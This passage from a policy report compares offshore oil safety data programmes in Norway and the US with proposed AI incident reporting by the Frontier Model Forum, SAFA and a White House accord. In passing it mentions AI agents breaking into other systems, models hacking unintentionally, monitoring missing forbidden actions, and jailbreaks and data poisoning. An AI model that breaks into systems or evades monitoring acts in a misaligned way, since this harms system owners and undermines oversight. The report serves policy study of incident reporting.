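| 3 | 8 | 16 | 1 | 25 | 0.600 | 1.20 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 24 | 0.040 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 24 | 0.040 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
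| 6 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 24 | 0.040 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In year 3 the number of events falls from 30 to 25, but the indicator rises twelvefold because of a single severe event. The three-year average, which RNNP also publishes, reduces the jump to less than fivefold. But the event keeps the average high for two more years, and the average then drops sharply in year 6 even though nothing on the platforms has changed.

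The problem grows as the industry gets safer, because each severe event makes up more of the total when there are fewer ordinary ones. Havtil therefore advises readers to pay less attention to single years.

The regulator sets the weights for the gravest events individually, so the events that can move the indicator most also depend most on judgement. It did this once for 2025, after water mixed with gas shot up through a drill floor during a cutting operation and the gas spread to several parts of the rig. This appears to be the incident on the drilling rig *Deepsea Bollsta* that Havtil singled out in its press release. In judging the incident's severity, the regulator considered that the volume was limited and that it happened on a mobile rig. The national indicator was still lower than in 2024.

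The standard weights are uncertain too. Across ten installations, the expected deaths from a medium-sized leak range from 0.0011 to 0.0205, an 18-fold difference. Havtil attributes such gaps partly to real differences between installations and partly to the methods of the firms that did the analyses. It describes its weight for a small leak, 0.0022, as the mean of the ten values it lists, but those values average 0.0009, so it presumably left some out or adjusted them.

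These uncertainties affect the trend less than the level, because the regulator uses the same weights for every year. When it revised them in 2020, it recalculated the whole series back to 2000. But fixed weights mean that the indicator doesn't reflect improvements in barriers. If gas detectors now catch leaks that they would have missed in 2000, a leak of the same size is still counted as equally deadly.

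The indicator leaves out helicopter incidents, although Havtil says helicopters account for a large share of the risk to offshore workers. A separate expert group classifies these incidents by how many barriers remained to prevent a fatal accident. The method also has no weights for onshore plants, because the plants differ too much and an accident could also harm their neighbours.

### Testing the barriers and asking the workers

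Precursors show how often something goes wrong, but not whether the next barrier would hold. For that, companies report the results of their routine tests of safety equipment. Each type of equipment has an industry norm for the share of tests that may fail. Havtil gives these results for 2025:

| Equipment | Facilities that tested it | Average tests per facility | Mean share of failures | Norm | Facilities above the norm |
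|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 73 | 452 | 0.2% | 1% | 3 |
| Gas detectors | 73 | 238 | 0.5% | 1% | 10 |
| Riser shutdown valves | 70 | 19 | 1.6% | 1% | 9 |
| Downhole safety valves | 85 | 86 | 1.9% | 2% | 26 |
| Blowdown valves | 65 | 50 | 1.4% | 1% | 20 |
| Deluge valves | 73 | 27 | 1.2% | 1% | 12 |
| Pressure safety valves | 71 | 71 | 2.5% | 4% | 14 |

Riser shutdown valves close off the pipes between the seabed and the platform, blowdown valves release gas from equipment in an emergency, and deluge valves let water onto a fire. All three were worse than the norm on average, while the detectors were well within it.

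These data have a big statistical advantage over accident counts. An average platform tests its fire detectors 452 times a year, so a change in their reliability can show up long before there is a fire. The advantage is much smaller for riser valves, which a typical platform tests only 19 times a year. A single failure is then a 5.3% failure rate, well above the 1% norm. Even if the platform's valves fail exactly 1% of the time, it has a 17% chance of missing the norm in a given year.

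The project calculates the average failure rate in two ways. If one platform has one failure in 20 tests and another has two in 980, pooling all the tests gives 3 failures in 1,000, or 0.3%, while averaging the two platforms' rates gives 2.6%. The first figure mostly reflects the platform that runs more tests, and the second depends mostly on the 20 tests at the other.

RNNP also tracks maintenance, where the latest figures are less reassuring. On fixed installations, the backlog of preventive maintenance nearly doubled in 2025 to its highest level since 2015, although the part most critical to safety fell somewhat. The reported hours of identified but unfinished repairs also rose, mainly because one operator started reporting more kinds of fault.

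The workers get a questionnaire every two years. In 2023 the project distributed 28,225 paper forms to people who were offshore during a six-week period and received 5,461 replies, a response rate of 19.3% by Vinnem's count. Havtil gives 23% for the same survey because it estimates the number of possible respondents from hours worked. In 2025 it received 6,349 replies, a response rate of 25.7%.

Participation was much higher in 2001, and Vinnem notes that the form has grown longer over the years. He also suspects that few temporary workers reply or even get the chance to. They make up only 4–5% of respondents and may well see different risks than permanent staff do. Havtil considers the respondents broadly representative but acknowledges that contractors' employees are somewhat underrepresented.

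The questionnaire provides a check on the other data, one that the companies can't supply themselves. Workers rate a statement about pressure not to report incidents that could "mess up the statistics", and their answers improved between 2023 and 2025. More than 40% of workers believe that poor maintenance has made their workplace less safe, which is consistent with the concern raised by the maintenance backlog. Havtil reports that this statement still has the worst rating, despite some improvement.

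### Twenty-five years of results

There were roughly 100 precursor events a year in the first years after 2000, with a peak of 120 in 2002. By 2013 the number was just under 40, and it stayed near that level for almost ten years. Leaks above 0.1 kg per second fell from about 40 a year to six in 2012. Serious injuries fell from about 50 a year to 23 over the same period.

In 2023 there were only 26 precursors and four leaks. Vinnem rightly said it remained to be seen whether this would last. If the true average was still 37 precursors a year, the Poisson formula gives about a 30% chance that at least one year in a decade would be that low. Havtil then counted 32 precursors in 2024 and again in 2025.

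The 32 events in 2025 were 15 well control incidents, six cases of damage to structures or marine systems, five leaks, three ships on a collision course and three collisions with vessels serving the installations. All five leaks and 14 of the well control incidents were in the smallest category. Nobody died in an accident on the shelf that year, though a worker was killed at the onshore plant at Mongstad. There were 23 serious injuries, or 0.53 per million hours worked.

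The regulator's press release gives 34 precursors instead of 32. It may have included two leaks from pipelines or subsea equipment that happened outside the safety zones around the installations. The summary report also gives three different totals for the survey statements that improved: 14, 13 and 6 out of 39. These are small errors in a programme with several rounds of checking, and readers can find them only because the programme publishes so much detail.

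Whether an incident rate rises or falls can also depend on the exposure measure, as some of the 2025 data show. On mobile rigs, the number of lifting incidents in the drilling area rose from 37 to 50. The rate per million hours of drilling work rose from 6.6 to 8.1, the highest since 2016. But the rate per well fell from 0.29 to 0.24, the lowest since 2019, because the rigs drilled 63% more wells with only 9% more hours.

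### Why the improvement stopped

Vinnem finds large improvements in precursors, leaks, injuries and barrier tests until about 2013, followed by ten years of little or no improvement. He suspects the oil price influenced this pattern, but says nobody has established a causal link.

The mechanism he offers is that operators made their suppliers renegotiate contracts when the price collapsed. A 2023 Safetec study for the regulator found that this had severely worsened suppliers' working conditions, and concluded that it would increase the risk of both injuries and major accidents.

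The number of precursors had already stopped falling before oil became cheap, so cheap oil can't be what first stopped the decline. Vinnem dates the price collapse to 2013, but oil traded at around $100 a barrel until the middle of 2014. According to Havtil, working hours on the shelf fell between 2014 and 2016.

Low oil prices could still have caused a setback afterwards. In 2026 a working group of unions, employers and authorities reviewed offshore safety. The resulting report, the Norwegian government's *Sikkerhet og arbeidsmiljø i havindustriene på norsk sokkel*, notes that several RNNP indicators had worsened in the run-up to 2017. Most safety indicators have improved since 2018, according to *New report*, a summary by NITO, one of the unions in the group. Safety may therefore have worsened and then recovered during the ten flat years.

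Rolf Bye, whom Vinnem cites, offers other explanations. One is the dominance of Equinor, the largest operator, which he suggests has less to fear from a bad safety reputation than a smaller company would and can impose harder terms on suppliers. He also thinks that companies expect the industry to wind down and so see less to lose. A simpler explanation is that the easiest improvements came first. After a programme has cut leaks from 40 to six, the few left may be the hardest to prevent.

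Each of these explanations could produce a flat line, so we can't tell from national totals which is right. We might be able to tell from data on individual companies. If supplier contracts were the main cause, safety should have suffered most at the operators that negotiated the toughest terms. Outsiders can't check this because RNNP doesn't publish results under company names.

Vinnem credits the project's first report with starting a process that greatly reduced accidents over about ten years. That is plausible, but, as with API's survey, there is no comparison group. After 2013, measurement continued in much the same way but the improvement stopped, so measurement alone is clearly not enough to keep safety improving.

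The project may have done more to settle the facts than to build trust between the parties. Vinnem writes that trust has gradually declined, and NITO reports that the unions see growing pressure on the relationship. Yet in 1999 the parties could not agree on whether safety was getting better or worse, while the 2026 working group agreed that the level of safety was stable and high. Its members still disagreed about the need for cost-cutting and its consequences.

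### Letters instead of names

When RNNP publishes results for individual companies, it replaces their names with codes. Each company learns only its own code, so it can see how it ranks but not which competitors are above or below it. The public sees only the spread of results. Vinnem says the project has published company results this way only for the frequency of unignited leaks, because other kinds of precursors are too rare to compare companies. For barrier tests, Havtil gives every installation a letter. Its chart for fire detectors shows that three installations missed the norm in 2025, but not which companies run them.

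The regulator knows more about companies' results than the public does, and according to Havtil's *What do we know about the risk level in the petroleum sector*, it uses RNNP data to plan its inspections and develop its rules. A company with poor results can therefore expect attention from an authority with the power to act, even if the public can't identify the company. API's members face no such consequence from API's survey.

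Code letters protect a company only if others can't guess which one it is. An unusually large operator such as Equinor would be easy to recognise in a chart of raw counts, and with only six AI companies, guessing would be even easier. Rates hide size better, but a company widely known to have had a bad year may still stand out.

Vinnem wants the project to allow proper comparison between companies, so that it is clearer which ones need to improve. He proposes a much broader indicator, combining major hazards with injuries, barrier tests, working conditions and the questionnaire, to provide enough data to justify separate figures for at least the large and medium-sized operators. He doesn't settle whether the codes should stay. *Development of a New Total Risk Indicator* (2016), a master's thesis, had already proposed combining precursors, barrier tests and survey results, because the decline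 in incidents had left less data.

The new indicator would be harder to understand than the current one, in which every event contributes an expected number of deaths. Somebody would have to decide how much a stuck valve counts relative to a worker's complaint about his supervisor. With the wrong weights, a company could make up for more gas leaks with better survey answers. Vinnem concedes that the new indicator would be less intuitive, that it would depend on the weights, and that readers would usually need to see its components anyway. Publishing company results for barrier tests alone would avoid having to weigh such different measures against each other, and he says there is a lot of barrier test data for production installations.

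Vinnem rejects another proposed extension of RNNP, to cyber and other security risks, and concludes that security needs a separate arrangement. Companies can discuss a corroded pipe in public without making it more likely to leak, but if they describe a gap in their defences, attackers may use it.

This is a serious objection for AI, because many of the incidents so far have been break-ins by AI agents, and an account of how they happened could help someone repeat them. It applies most to detailed descriptions and barrier tests. The total number of break-ins across the industry would be of little use to an attacker, but he could use a published figure for how often one developer's monitoring misses a forbidden action to decide where to try first.

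## Confidential and mandatory reporting in US offshore waters

In Norway, the authority that inspects oil platforms also reads the companies' safety data. The United States has separated these jobs for its most sensitive offshore data. The offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), pays for a programme called SafeOCS, but another agency, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, receives the reports and may not tell BSEE who sent them. (OCS stands for Outer Continental Shelf, the seabed under federal control. Nearly all the drilling there is in the Gulf of Mexico.)

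SafeOCS is one of several programmes that the US government and industry set up or made compulsory after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, which killed 11 people and spilled about 4.9 million barrels of oil.

| Programme | Who receives the data | Compulsory? | What companies report | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSEE-0131 form | The regulator | Yes | Injuries, hours worked, small oil spills | 99.3% of production (2024) |
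| SafeOCS equipment programmes | Statistics bureau | Yes | Failures of well control equipment and safety valves | About 65% of valve failures (2019), under 59% (2020) |
| SafeOCS Industry Safety Data | Statistics bureau | No | Near misses and other safety events | 92% of Gulf production (2020), 87% (2021) |
| Center for Offshore Safety survey | Industry body | No | Serious incidents, overdue maintenance | 78% of activity (2024) |

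### How SafeOCS works

BSEE and the statistics bureau agreed to set up SafeOCS in August 2013. They modelled it on aviation's near-miss reporting programmes. BSEE's *SafeOCS Confidential Reporting System* (2017) presents it as a way around the legal and commercial obstacles that keep companies from sharing safety data.

At first BSEE wanted individual workers to report near misses as they happened. According to *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data* (Collia and Moreau, 2019), companies preferred to report events themselves, after verifying the details. Collia managed the programme, and Moreau, a former ExxonMobil safety manager, advised it. Verified reports are probably more accurate, but they leave out any event that the company never recorded.

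Nine companies tried out the voluntary part of the programme, which works like this:

1. The company signs an agreement with the bureau on what data it will send, for which years and in what format.
2. It uploads its own incident records through a secure website.
3. Bureau staff and independent industry experts translate the records into a common set of fields. They also merge duplicates, because an operator and its drilling contractor may both report the same event.
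4. Analysts look for trends, and a team that includes company representatives reviews the pooled data. The representatives can see their own company's records but not their competitors'.
5. A review board checks that readers can't work out who supplied the data, and the bureau's confidentiality officer decides what to release.

The pilot pooled 8,631 events from 2014 to 2017. About 80% had consequences, such as an injury or damage, although BSEE had planned the programme for near misses. The share would have been lower if the bureau had included workers' routine safety observations.

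Letting companies keep their own formats made it easier to take part but harder to compare the data. For example, most events happened during "normal/routine activities", but that category had no standard definition, and some companies may have included crane lifts in it.

### What the statistics law protects

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 (CIPSEA) lets a federal statistical agency promise to use the data it collects only for statistics. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Supporting Statement* explains how this applies to SafeOCS. The bureau can't give an identifiable report to BSEE, any other agency or the public, even in response to a subpoena or freedom of information request. Anyone at the bureau who discloses such a report commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The company experts who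 help with the review sign non-disclosure agreements and count as agents of the bureau, so they face the same penalties.

Collia and Moreau add that courts may not admit a report as evidence, and that the government can't use one for enforcement or to write regulations. The protection covers the original report, any follow-up investigation report the company sends, the bureau's working papers and the experts' analyses of causes. The bureau can disclose an identifiable report for other purposes only if the company consents.

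The law protects the report, but the same facts usually exist elsewhere. If a valve fails on a platform, there may be a maintenance log, crew emails, and witnesses. An injured worker's lawyer can't use the SafeOCS report but may still be able to get the log. A BSEE inspector who finds the broken valve can cite the operator for it, whether or not the operator has reported it to SafeOCS. The published SafeOCS findings and recommended safety measures aren't confidential.

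CIPSEA therefore protects a company from legal trouble caused by the report itself, but not from legal trouble over the event it describes. A similar law for AI incident reports would leave the same gap, because developers keep transcripts of what their agents do, and these could be used as evidence.

### Equipment failures

Two of the three SafeOCS programmes are mandatory. One covers well control equipment, mainly the blowout preventer, a stack of valves that can seal a well in an emergency. The other covers valves that shut off the flow from producing wells.

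An operator has 30 days to report a failure of well control equipment and 120 days to investigate the cause. According to the US National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023), operators reported 4,633 failures from 2017 to 2021. They found more than 85% of these failures while the equipment was not in operation, mainly during maintenance, inspections and tests. Only one failure let fluid leak from a well.

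These data also show why a company with many reported failures isn't necessarily less safe. Some faults are serious enough that the crew has to pull up the blowout preventer for repair. Operators that pull it up more often between operations tend to do so less often during operations, when it is riskier.

Reported failures of well control equipment fell by 61%, from 995 in 2019 to 389 in 2021. According to BSEE (2025), the number of new wells fell by 28% over the same period, so lower activity probably explains only part of the drop. The equipment may have become more reliable, or operators may have reported a smaller share of failures.

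The statistics bureau was able to check reports of production valve failures against other sources, including violations recorded by BSEE inspectors. It estimated that operators had failed to report almost 35% of these failures in 2019 and more than 41% in 2020.

Operators reported 225 valve failures in 2019 and 101 in 2020, a fall of 55%. If these were 65% and 59% of the true totals, there were about 346 and 171 failures, a fall of 51%. Correcting for underreporting therefore appears to change the trend little. But BSEE's inspectors issued 58% fewer violations for production in 2020 than in 2019, although they carried out nearly as many inspections. With fewer violations to check the reports against, the bureau may have missed more of the unreported failures in 2020, and the real fall could be smaller than 51%.

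The separation between the two agencies makes the reporting duty harder to enforce, because BSEE can't see the reports and so can't easily tell who has failed to file one. In 2022 BSEE proposed that operators report failures of well control equipment directly to it, arguing that this would get it the information sooner. In January 2026 operators were still reporting to the statistics bureau, according to SafeOCS's *Latest Updates* (2026).

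The bureau still publishes results from both equipment programmes on online dashboards, which it updates every month. In January 2026 it also released a special report on safety valves inside wells, based on failures from 2017 to 2024 and on information from manufacturers. The report groups the valves by design, so engineers can learn from it without knowing whose well a valve was in. This makes equipment failures easier to anonymise than most accidents.

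### The voluntary near-miss programme

The third SafeOCS programme, Industry Safety Data, grew from nine companies in the pilot to 22 by May 2022. Sixteen were operators, which together accounted for about 92% of Gulf production in 2020 and 87% in 2021. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics had allowed for up to 100 companies a year when it sought approval for the programme in 2018.

The voluntary programme included 16 companies, but 55 filed BSEE's compulsory form for 2020, so about 39 smaller operators were still outside the programme.

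Production is a poor measure of how many failures a programme covers. According to the National Academies, more than 79% of the valve failures reported in 2019 and 2020 were on low-production wells in shallow water. Shallow-water operators also averaged 11 deficiencies in audits of their safety management, while deepwater operators averaged five. Large producers still matter a great deal, because a deepwater blowout can do much more damage. But a programme covering 92% of production could miss a large share of equipment failures. An AI programme that measured its coverage by computing power might also overestimate the share of failures it covers.

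The programme collects some of the events that API and IOGP leave to each company, such as the opening of a relief valve or an overdue equipment test. JPT's *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data Program* (2020) describes plans for a dashboard where a company could compare its data with industry totals. A public dashboard opened in February 2022 with data for 2018 to 2020. When the National Academies reviewed the programme, it had no exposure measure, so nobody could calculate rates from its data.

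The voluntary programme appears to have produced few new results since then. Its form expired in November 2021, and the government did not reinstate its approval until March 2023, according to omb.report, a website that tracks federal paperwork. SafeOCS has regularly announced new data on equipment failures, but its last news item specifically about the voluntary programme, from July 2024, covers a conference presentation on dropped objects.

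The programme hasn't closed, though. SafeOCS's *About ISD* describes it as ongoing and invites companies to join. In April 2026, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *60-Day notice and request for comments* announced a plan to renew the approval, which was due to expire on 31 May. Researchers can also apply for access to the data through a federal catalogue entry, NSF's *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data Reporting*.

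### The compulsory annual form

The BSEE-0131 form is much simpler. Once a year, each operator reports to BSEE its injuries and illnesses, its hours worked and its oil spills of less than one barrel. The form was voluntary until 2010. In the first mandatory year, the companies that filed accounted for 84% of production, and since 2014 the share has exceeded 98% every year. The 52 companies that filed for 2024 accounted for 99.3%, according to BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Performance Trends for Industry Benchmarking* (2025).

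Coverage is much lower when measured by platforms. In 2024 those 52 companies had 1,010 of the 1,413 platforms, or 71%, down from 90% a year earlier. The other 403 platforms belonged to companies that produced less than 1% of the oil and gas, so many of those platforms were probably idle, though workers can still be injured on idle platforms and idle platforms can still leak.

The missing platforms seem to have distorted one of BSEE's trends. BSEE reported that the rate of small oil spills fell by 28% in 2024, from 0.32 to 0.23 per platform or drilling rig. It defines this rate as spills divided by the total number of active rigs and platforms belonging to companies that filed. Those companies had 330 spills and 1,010 platforms, and there were 49 rigs, which gives a rate of 0.31, hardly changed from 0.32. We get 0.23 if we count all 1,413 platforms, including those whose owners reported nothing.

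Operators counted even injuries in different ways. Until BSEE revised the form in 2019, it had a line for "Recordables", which some operators took to mean all recordable injuries and others only the less serious ones. For 2022, operators reported 358 cases that led to days off work, restricted duties or a job transfer, but only 55 remain after excluding the COVID-19 illnesses that some operators had chosen to include.

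BSEE's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026) corrects errors in the figures for 2020 to 2024 and adds those for 2025. Operators reported 162 injuries and illnesses in 69.5 million hours, or 0.47 per 200,000 hours, down from 0.58 in 2024. The new table omits fires, losses of well control and platform counts because readers had been unsure which figures came from the form. The Marine Minerals Administration, which absorbed BSEE in July 2026, publishes such data elsewhere on its website. The omissions make the table's sources clearer, but readers can no longer tell from it how many platforms are missing.

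### What the data show about major accidents

Fires and losses of well control are better indicators than injuries of the risk of another Deepwater Horizon. BSEE collects data on both through separate incident reports, but neither shows a clear trend.

Fires per platform or rig tripled between 2018 and 2024. But in 2019, BSEE clarified that soot, charring, melting or a smell can be evidence of a reportable fire. In 2024, 64% of reported fires involved no visible flame, and only 2% were in the most severe category.

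Losses of well control fell from five in 2023 to none in 2024. The average since 2010 is about three a year. If the true average were still three, a year with none would occur by chance about once every 20 years.

A National Academies committee found in 2023 that the industry and BSEE had made important improvements in collecting indicators since Deepwater Horizon. But most trends covered only a short period, and companies reported and shared data incompletely. The committee concluded that the data were not yet good enough to estimate the industry's risk of a major accident, so people would have to rely on qualitative indicators and expert judgement. BSEE keeps much of its data on individual operators and facilities for its own inspections and reviews, and the committee saw benefits in making more of it available.

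### The Center for Offshore Safety survey

After Deepwater Horizon, a national commission called for an industry-funded safety organisation like the one nuclear power companies run. The industry created the Center for Offshore Safety, which has surveyed its members since 2013.

Its most serious category includes any event with a death, five or more injuries, a Tier 1 release, a loss of well control, at least $1 million of damage or a large oil spill. The National Academies object that the category mixes injuries to workers with process safety events. The count can also vary widely from year to year, as members had four such events in 2019, 14 in 2020 and 10 in 2021.

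Unlike API and IOGP, the survey compares companies on a leading indicator, the share of planned maintenance, inspection and testing of critical equipment that each member completed. In 2021 operators completed 89.2% on average, but one completed only 72.4%. The published range shows this gap without identifying the operator.

The members' share of working hours on the shelf rose from about 60% in 2019 to more than two-thirds in 2020. The center puts its coverage of activity in 2024 at 78%. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore safety, checked the 2024 figure against BSEE's hours and found it accurate, but argues that a share of hours is a poor indicator of the share of incidents.

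The blog lists LLOG, Cantium, Walter, W&T, Cox and many smaller companies as operators that did not take part. Cox had by far the most violations in 2024. Only two drilling contractors were members, and the survey includes accidents involving other drilling contractors only if they were working for a member. The companies that do most of the work on shallow-water platforms weren't members either.

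According to the blog, the survey captured only three of the 12 occupational deaths from 2020 to 2024. Four of the nine it missed happened in a single helicopter crash on a non-member's platform. Excluding that crash, the survey captured three of eight, still a low share for a group with most of the working hours. The deaths are too few to prove that non-members are more dangerous, and one of the deaths the survey missed occurred during work for a member.

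Even the total number of deaths is uncertain. BSEE's table lists 17 occupational deaths for the same five years, three of them linked to COVID-19. It lists five for 2022, while the charts BSEE published in the same month show one.

### Does confidentiality bring companies in?

Confidentiality probably helped persuade some companies to take part. According to Collia and Moreau, CIPSEA and the agreements with the bureau satisfied the legal concerns of the nine pilot companies, and more companies joined afterwards. But Collia and Moreau both worked on the programme, and the nine companies had already volunteered.

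CIPSEA offered every company on the shelf the same protection, but most operators still didn't join. They must have distrusted the promise or had other reasons. A small operator may have nobody to spare for the paperwork. It also gains little by joining, because the bureau publishes the industry-wide results for everyone. The bureau can't tell BSEE who takes part, so BSEE can't use the programme's records to give participants credit or ask the others why they haven't joined.

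Mandatory reporting worked better for the BSEE-0131 form, which covered nearly all production without CIPSEA's protection. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because injuries and hours are much less sensitive than near misses. Reports of valve failures were also mandatory, but they were incomplete even with CIPSEA's protection. The time needed to file one is probably not the main reason, since the bureau estimates it at one hour, according to PolicyRisk's *Offshore Oil Barriers Get Reporting Renewal*.

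Most of the companies missing from the center's survey are small, and small companies may stay out whatever their safety record. The worst performers may also stay out because they have the most to hide, and Cox's absence fits that explanation. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the participation of small operators with good and bad records.

Bud's Offshore Energy proposes requiring every operator to participate, through contracts or, if necessary, regulation. An independent body with no ties to industry lobbyists would collect and audit the reports and name the companies responsible for the more serious incidents. Norway's RNNP already has broader coverage than the voluntary American programmes.

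Naming companies would probably do little to discourage reports of deaths and large fires, which are hard to hide. It would be more likely to discourage reports of near misses, because often only the company knows that one has happened. Auditors could check whether a company has reported every near miss in its records, but they would find it much harder to detect those its staff never wrote down.

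## The Frontier Model Forum and a new industry standards body as collectors

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the AI industry has to the trade associations that run the oil surveys. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum has the same tax status as API but, unlike API, has a policy against lobbying. Its members have signed an agreement to exchange confidential safety information, but so far they exchange warnings, not the numbers needed for a survey.

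### What the members share

All the members signed the agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that somebody could exploit. Examples are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting corrupt examples in the training data).
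- **Threats** are attempts to break into frontier models or manipulate them. Members can share who might be behind an attack and how it works.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to build biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

The Forum reached this agreement 20 months after its launch. It spent about a year of that time working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers.

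The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use information they receive. All nine concern safety or security. They include testing models, detecting threats and planning for incidents. If Google learns of a jailbreak that works on Anthropic's model, it may use the prompt to test and repair its own model, but not to win over Anthropic's customers.

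The Frontier Model Forum reported its first results in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security flaws. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or dangerous ends. In May it added that the shared information had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

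Outsiders can check who belongs to the Forum and what the agreement allows, but not whether it has made any model safer. None of the Forum's public accounts gives the number of warnings, the members that sent them or the share that led to a fix. Six companies could make the same claims whether each had sent one warning or a thousand. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists only three publications on the subject, the latest from May.

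The Forum has to keep jailbreaks that still work secret, but it could easily publish how many jailbreaks its members shared last year and the median time they took to fix one. The time to fix would be more useful, because a rising number of jailbreaks could mean either weaker safeguards or a better search for flaws.

### The exchange compared with a survey

| Feature | API's refinery survey | The Forum's exchange, as it has described it |
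|---|---|---|
| Event counts | Tier 1 and Tier 2 events at each site | None published |
| Exposure data | Hours worked | None mentioned |
| Fixed definitions | Numerical thresholds with worked examples | Three broad categories with examples |
| Yearly cycle | Returns every first quarter | Continuous sharing, no reporting period |
| Published aggregate | Yearly totals and rates | None, only general statements about results |

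The Forum's brief explains that if the definition of a reportable incident is vague, each company will interpret it differently and nobody can compare the results. The brief makes this point about reports to governments, but it also applies to the Forum's own categories. If an agent breaks into another company's systems without anyone attacking or tricking it, one member might call this a vulnerability, because the model did not work as intended. Another might call it a capability of concern, and a third might decide that it fits neither category. This overlap would make the counts in a survey meaningless, though it does little harm in an exchange of warnings, where the other members get the information under either label.

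The nine permitted uses are also too narrow, since they don't mention comparing members with one another or publishing an industry figure. "Safety research", which is on the list, might cover both, but members would probably want a clear amendment before handing over their numbers.

To run a survey, the Forum would have to add:

- a definition of at least one countable event, with a threshold
- an exposure measure that every member can supply
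- a yearly return from every member, including those with nothing to report
- somebody to check the returns who doesn't work for a member
- permission to publish an industry figure
- a way for non-members to take part

Handling the data would take little work, since the Forum would have only six returns, while the American Petroleum Institute (API) handles data from 92 refineries. Reaching agreement would take longer, judging by the 20 months the Forum needed for the exchange and the two years API needed to write RP 754.

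The survey should probably be separate from the exchange. Meserole wants information channels to focus on "signal rather than volume", which makes sense for warnings, because engineers who receive too many will miss the important ones. A survey also needs routine events and counts of zero. IOGP similarly collects event descriptions on one form and counts on another.

The Frontier Model Forum does not want to be a channel for compulsory reports. In slides of the same title, presented at a NIST workshop two days after the brief came out, it states that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It argues that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels, though governments will have to settle that question. If the Forum is right, it has a strong reason to count near misses itself, because otherwise its members may learn from individual cases without anyone knowing whether near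 misses are becoming more common.

### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have said little on the record about their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The name, the timetable and most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, so SAFA is best regarded as a plan for now.

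李 gives the most detailed summary of that report in the Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which lists four planned functions. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how they should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself.

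Pooling incident counts isn't on the list, but common reporting rules would give a collector the shared definition that a survey needs.

The three companies are modeling SAFA on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Brokerage firms must send FINRA summary figures on written customer complaints every quarter. FINRA can insist on this because federal law obliges most brokers to join and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. SAFA would have neither compulsory membership nor government oversight. Stan reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but the draft executive order for it didn't win enough support within the administration. Nobody has yet explained what SAFA could do to a member that refused to report.

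It is also unclear how SAFA would relate to the Forum. In June, Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than setting up new institutions, but by September half of the Forum's members were setting one up. 李 cites a person who had worked with the Forum and doubted that such bodies solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body in response to public concern.

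The Forum seems the better collector in the near term, because it already exists and has twice as many members as SAFA has founders. SAFA might be better suited to writing the definitions, since that is closer to its planned work. The two bodies might each count by their own rules, a problem API and AFPM avoid by both using RP 754.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is supposed to monitor its models, including for unintended hacking, and have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of its board is supposed to oversee the process.

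The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They could use these meetings to agree on a common indicator, but the Accord doesn't require one. The Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method either, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The companies met administration officials on 3 December and set some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees review compliance by then. The published milestones don't include a shared count of incidents.

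The auditors could still be very useful to a survey, because figures that companies volunteer are hard to trust if nobody checks them against the companies' records. The Accord gives outside auditors a reason to look at a company's monitoring, and an auditor who is already testing whether the company detects unintended hacking could also confirm how many cases it found.

### Which developers each body would cover

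The Forum and the Accord each have six companies, but not the same six. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the signing but did not sign the accord.

| Company | In the Forum | Signed the Accord | Planning SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
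| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) | No | Yes | No |

Other developers are outside all three, including Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and DeepSeek in China. Mistral and Cohere might be willing to join a survey. They signed a declaration in November that commits companies to monitor their models closely and report on them, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it too, but Google and Meta did not.

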